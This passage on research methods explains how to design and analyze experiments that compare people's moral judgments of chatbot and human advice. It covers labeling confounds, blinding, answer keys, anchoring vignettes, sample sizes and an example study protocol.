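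Any information the label gives about competence should also be the same in both groups. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants in one group read that an "expert AI model" trained in US policy had produced the message, and picked which of ten such models to hear from. Making them choose is a clever way to get them to notice the label. But if the comparison group reads only that "a person" wrote the message, the measured effect of the label will include the effect of the claimed expertise.

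### Blind ratings and matched texts

If the aim is to compare texts by the standard people apply to each other, raters shouldn't know or be able to guess the source. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, came close. They gave 20 mental health columns from a Swedish newspaper to GPT-4 as examples, and asked it to answer six other readers' letters in the style of a professional columnist. They then removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points. The 43 clinicians who compared these answers with the newspaper's own identified the source correctly only 45 percent of the time, about as often as by chance.

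Because the clinicians guessed so poorly, a penalty for suspected AI would have fallen about equally on the AI's answers and the experts'. Their guesses were still closely related to their ratings. On a 5-point scale of emotional empathy, the answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12, and those they attributed to AI averaged 2.42. The answers actually written by AI averaged 3.45, and those written by experts averaged 3.05. As in the earlier experiments with paid guesses, the clinicians may have disliked an answer first and then suspected that AI wrote it.

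Raters' guesses about whether a person or a machine was the source are useful for checking whether the blinding worked, but not for measuring bias. The evaluator should ask for these guesses after all the moral ratings, since asking earlier would make every rater look for signs of a machine. In a pilot study, the evaluator can also ask how confident the raters are and what gave the source away, and use the answers to fix the texts.

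Matching can leave the human texts sounding more human than the model's. Festor and colleagues chose the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source, using earlier ratings of texts written to sound human, but the human texts still averaged 4.87 out of 5 for sounding human, compared with 4.40 for GPT-4's. Selected or edited texts also differ from what a chatbot's users normally see. An evaluator with enough resources should test both the original and matched versions to see how much matching changes the model's lead.

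An evaluator should collect the human answers as carefully as the model's. The physicians in Ruben and colleagues' experiment had been answering strangers on a forum, without pay or a continuing relationship. Coders who didn't know the sources rated how rushed each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, and the physicians averaged 2.42 against ChatGPT's 1.11. To compare a chatbot with professionals at work, the evaluator should give the professionals a normal amount of time and the same instructions about length as the chatbot.

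### Norms, wrongness, blame and refusals

Asking only how ethical an answer is combines several judgments that can differ depending on whether the agent is a person or a machine. An evaluator should therefore ask separately what the agent should do, whether what it did was wrong, and how much blame it deserves.

Participants should answer the norm question before they learn what the agent did. People who have just said that an adviser should keep a secret may, merely to be consistent, call it wrong to reveal one. Asking separate groups about the norm, wrongness and blame best avoids this, but it requires three times as many people. As a compromise, everyone can answer the norm question first, and a random half can then judge wrongness while the others judge blame.

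Participants should also be able to answer that a question makes no sense for this agent, whether the agent is a person or a machine. Otherwise, people who reject machines as targets of blame may rate the machine's blame as zero. Asking participants to explain their answers in a sentence or two, as Chen and Xie's experiment did, will reveal some of the refusals that this option misses. Two coders can sort these explanations independently after someone else has replaced words such as "robot" and "nurse" with "the agent". The evaluator then reports the share of participants who refused and the results with and without those participants.

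### Scoring a model against two keys

When a test scores a model against stored human answers, the evaluator can collect those answers from two randomly assigned groups, asking one what a professional should do in each case and the other what a chatbot should do. The evaluator should then report the model's score against each set of answers. If the aim is to guide developers, the evaluator can ask a third group how developers should design the chatbot to respond.

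If a model agrees with the majority on 78 percent of questions under the professional key and 84 percent under the chatbot key, the evaluator should report both figures. The evaluator should also list the cases where the keys differ, because a developer may want to know where people want a chatbot to depart from professional practice.

Each extra key needs as many participants as the first. If the groups are small, two keys can also disagree by chance on closely divided questions, even if people apply the same norm to both agents. For example, if 55 percent of the public would say yes to a question, most people in a sample of 50 will say no about one time in five.

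A simple check is to randomly split the group that judged the professional, make an answer key from each half, and score the model against both. If the two scores also differ by about 6 points, the gap between 78 and 84 percent is not good evidence of a different standard for chatbots. Smaller groups produce noisier keys, so the check is somewhat too cautious.

### Fixing the scale

Two raters can give the same answer different scores because they use the scale differently. A rubric reduces this problem by replacing "How ethical is this answer?" with specific checks, such as whether the answer mentions the risk to a child. These checks also leave raters less room to judge an answer as "good for a machine". But a rubric covers only the points its writers thought to include.

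Forced choices remove differences in severity, but they can't show whether both answers are bad, and they can produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two language models scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the same models had to pick a winner, they often changed their choice when asked again. Allowing ties, switching the order of the answers and repeating the comparison would expose such unstable choices.

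Anchoring vignettes keep the rating scale but measure how each person uses it. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The respondents also rated five fictional people on the same scale, including a man who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the fictional people, the order of the two countries reversed.

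An evaluator could do the same with three fixed answers to an ethical question, one poor, one middling and one good. In this invented example, two raters score them together with the answer under test:

| Rater was told that | Poor | Middling | Good | Answer under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional wrote all four | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| A chatbot wrote all four | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Judging by the raw scores, the answer is better when it comes from a chatbot, but both raters placed it between the middling and good anchors. In King and colleagues' simplest method, the corrected score is 1 if the answer falls below the lowest anchor, 2 if it equals that anchor, 3 if it falls between the lowest and the next, and so on. With three anchors, the corrected scores run from 1 to 7, and both raters' scores become 5.

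The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a rater uses the scale the same way for the anchors and for the answer under test. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, all raters see the same level of quality in any given anchor. The second assumption would fail if an anchor included the sentence "I went through this myself", which may be comforting from a person but is false from a chatbot.

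The anchors' label also determines what the correction removes. If raters think a chatbot wrote both the answer and the anchors, comparing the two cancels a general shift in their scores, even one that comes from a stricter standard they sincerely hold for chatbots. Removing that shift is useful for comparing texts, but it would defeat the purpose of testing whether people find the advice acceptable from a chatbot.

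Anchors require several more ratings from each person, and some raters will give two anchors the same score or put them in the wrong order, which makes the corrected score less precise. King and colleagues also developed a statistical version that needs anchor ratings from only some participants. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* describes later methods for choosing the most informative anchors.

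### One at a time or side by side

People can reverse their moral preferences when they see two options together. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used two dilemmas. In one, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar toward one worker and saves three. In the other, flipping a switch drops a man in front of the boxcar and saves five. When people saw only one dilemma, 75.5 percent would divert the boxcar and 41 percent would drop the man. Among people who saw both emergencies at once and had time to flip only one switch, 45 percent dropped the man, 18 percent diverted the boxcar, and 37 percent did nothing.

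Adding a third option explains part of the fall from 75.5 to 18 percent, but it can't explain why dropping the man became more popular than diverting the boxcar. *Moral preference reversals* found a similar reversal in ratings. When participants judged the acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few, but they didn't when they judged the acts together.

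Side-by-side presentation can also remove a difference. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, participants rated two candidates 0.47 standard deviations apart when evaluating them separately, but only 0.05 apart when evaluating them together. Automatic judges can be sensitive to the format too. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) found no robust gap when seven models rated how morally sound "a human" and "an AI system" were in separate prompts, but the models favored the human when they rated both on one scale with a dog, a calculator, a corporation and a professional.

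Numbers are easier to evaluate when people can compare them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, had people judge two cancer treatments, one that saved more patients and one that caused less suffering. Participants gave survival more weight when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one at a time. They also gave it more weight when they stated how many survivors would make the treatments equally ethical than when they chose or rated a treatment. So an evaluator who replaces ratings with another task may change the moral judgment as well as how it is measured.

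These experiments don't show which format gives the right answer, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says that evidence of reversals leaves open whether either format is reliable. The evaluator can choose the format that resembles the decision being studied. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually reads one answer, while a clinic choosing an advice service would compare several. One study can also use both formats. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants first evaluated four pieces of advice one by one, then ranked three versions side by side for a situation they had not seen before.

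### How many people and how many texts

Suppose that 71 percent of people approve of an act by one agent and 63 percent approve of the same act by another, roughly the gap between Chen and Xie's repairman and their engineers. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.71 × 0.29 + 0.63 × 0.37] / 0.08²

The 0.08 is the gap, and the bracketed term is the random variation in the two groups' answers. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The result is about 540 people per group, or 1,080 in total. With 250 per group, about the size of Chen and Xie's groups, the chance of detecting the gap is slightly under half.

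Detecting an interaction takes far more participants than detecting a difference between two groups. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes random variation from four groups instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 8 percentage points takes about 1,080 people in each of the four cells, or 4,320 in total. Detecting one of 4 points takes four times as many, more than 17,000. A small study that finds "no interaction" is therefore often weak evidence that none exists.

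These figures assume that each person gives one answer. If people judge several texts, the evaluator can use a multilevel model, which allows for some raters being generous and some texts being good:

rating = average + text effect + label effect + interaction + rater + item + error

This extends the earlier rating equation to a crossed design. The rater term is how severely each person rates, and the item term is how far a text's ratings usually fall above or below those of other texts. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, raters accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in overall quality and texts for 19 percent. A model that ignored these terms would treat five ratings by one person as if five people had given them, making its estimates look more precise than they are.

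Adding raters can't make up for having too few texts. Given the 19 percent figure, a comparison of five texts from each source would have a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, even with unlimited raters. With 50 texts from each, the margin would fall to about 0.17 standard deviations. Having both sources answer the same questions reduces it further. Franke Föyen and colleagues used only six letters, so their results may depend heavily on those letters and on the columnists who answered them.

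Before averaging several questions into one score, the evaluator should test measurement invariance. The crossed design makes this easier because the same texts appear under both labels, so the real quality is the same for each label. The evaluator first fits a model that lets each question's slope and intercept differ between labels, then one that holds them equal. If the second model fits clearly worse, at least one question works differently for people and machines.

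Festor and colleagues' second experiment shows why a single total score could mislead. The AI label reliably lowered agreement that the author seemed to share the advisee's emotions or experiences, but not agreement that the author recognized those emotions. The first result need not be prejudice, since a chatbot has never been through a breakup. A score meant to measure only the text should leave out questions about whether the author shares the advisee's emotions or experiences.

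### What statistics can't decide

Suppose the model estimates a label effect of −0.3. Subtracting this effect from the ratings shows how the advice would score if people judged it as a person's, while the unadjusted ratings show how acceptable they find it from a chatbot. Both scores come from the same data, and a significance test cannot show which one the evaluator should use.

Adjusting for raters' attitudes doesn't solve the problem. Festor and colleagues found that people with a more positive view of AI generally gave higher ratings, and that adjusting for these attitudes left the main results unchanged. An evaluator could calculate what the ratings would be if everyone were neutral about AI, but neutral people may be wrong about how a chatbot should behave, and people who distrust chatbots may have good reasons. Choosing a standard requires a moral argument, which the evaluator should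 write down before seeing the results.

### An example protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's advice on family dilemmas is as ethical as a psychologist's. A complete study could go as follows.

1. **Set the standard.** The main question is whether the advice meets the standard for a psychologist who knows only what the letter says. The second is whether people find it acceptable from a chatbot. The evaluator registers both, with 8 percentage points as the smallest difference that matters.

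2. **Collect the letters and answers.** The evaluator gathers 60 letters that the model can't have seen in training, with the writers' permission. Twenty psychologists each answer three, and the chatbot answers all 60. Both have the same word limit and may not claim personal experience. An editor removes greetings and bullet points but keeps the originals.

3. **Check for dangerous mistakes.** Two other psychologists, who don't know the sources, mark factual errors and unsafe advice, which ordinary raters could miss.

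4. **Build two keys.** One group of 600 people says which of several courses of action a psychologist should recommend, and another 600 say which a chatbot should recommend. Each person reads ten letters, which gives 100 answers per letter for each key. Coders who don't know the sources record which course each piece of advice recommends, and the evaluator scores both advisers against both keys.

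5. **Assign the labels.** New raters learn that a psychologist wrote all the advice, that a chatbot did, or nothing about the source. The label appears on every page. Each rater reads four letters, two with a psychologist's answer and two with the chatbot's.

6. **Ask the questions.** For each answer, raters say whether the adviser should have given this advice. A random half then judge wrongness and the others judge blame, with an option to say that the question makes no sense. They rate how ethical the advice is from 1 to 7 and explain their view in a sentence. At the end, they rate three anchor answers under the same label.

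7. **Compare and check.** Raters choose between two answers to a new letter, with ties allowed. Those with a label then say what they were told and whether they believed it, and those without one guess the sources. Everyone learns the truth before leaving.

8. **Recruit enough people.** Each rater judges both kinds of text, so their general severity cancels out of the interaction. If raters account for 29 percent of the variation here too, about 380 people per label are enough to detect an interaction of 8 points, or 1,140 in all. Recruiting about 1,430 allows for losing a fifth of them. A pilot should check the 29 percent figure.

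9. **Analyze and report.** The evaluator fits the multilevel model, tests the rating questions for invariance, and reports the text effect, label effect and interaction with their margins of error. The report includes everyone who received a label, the share who refused to judge the chatbot, and the scores against both keys. If the chatbot's advice does better when raters attribute it to a psychologist but falls below the psychologists' when the labels are correct, the report gives both results and says which one answers the main question.
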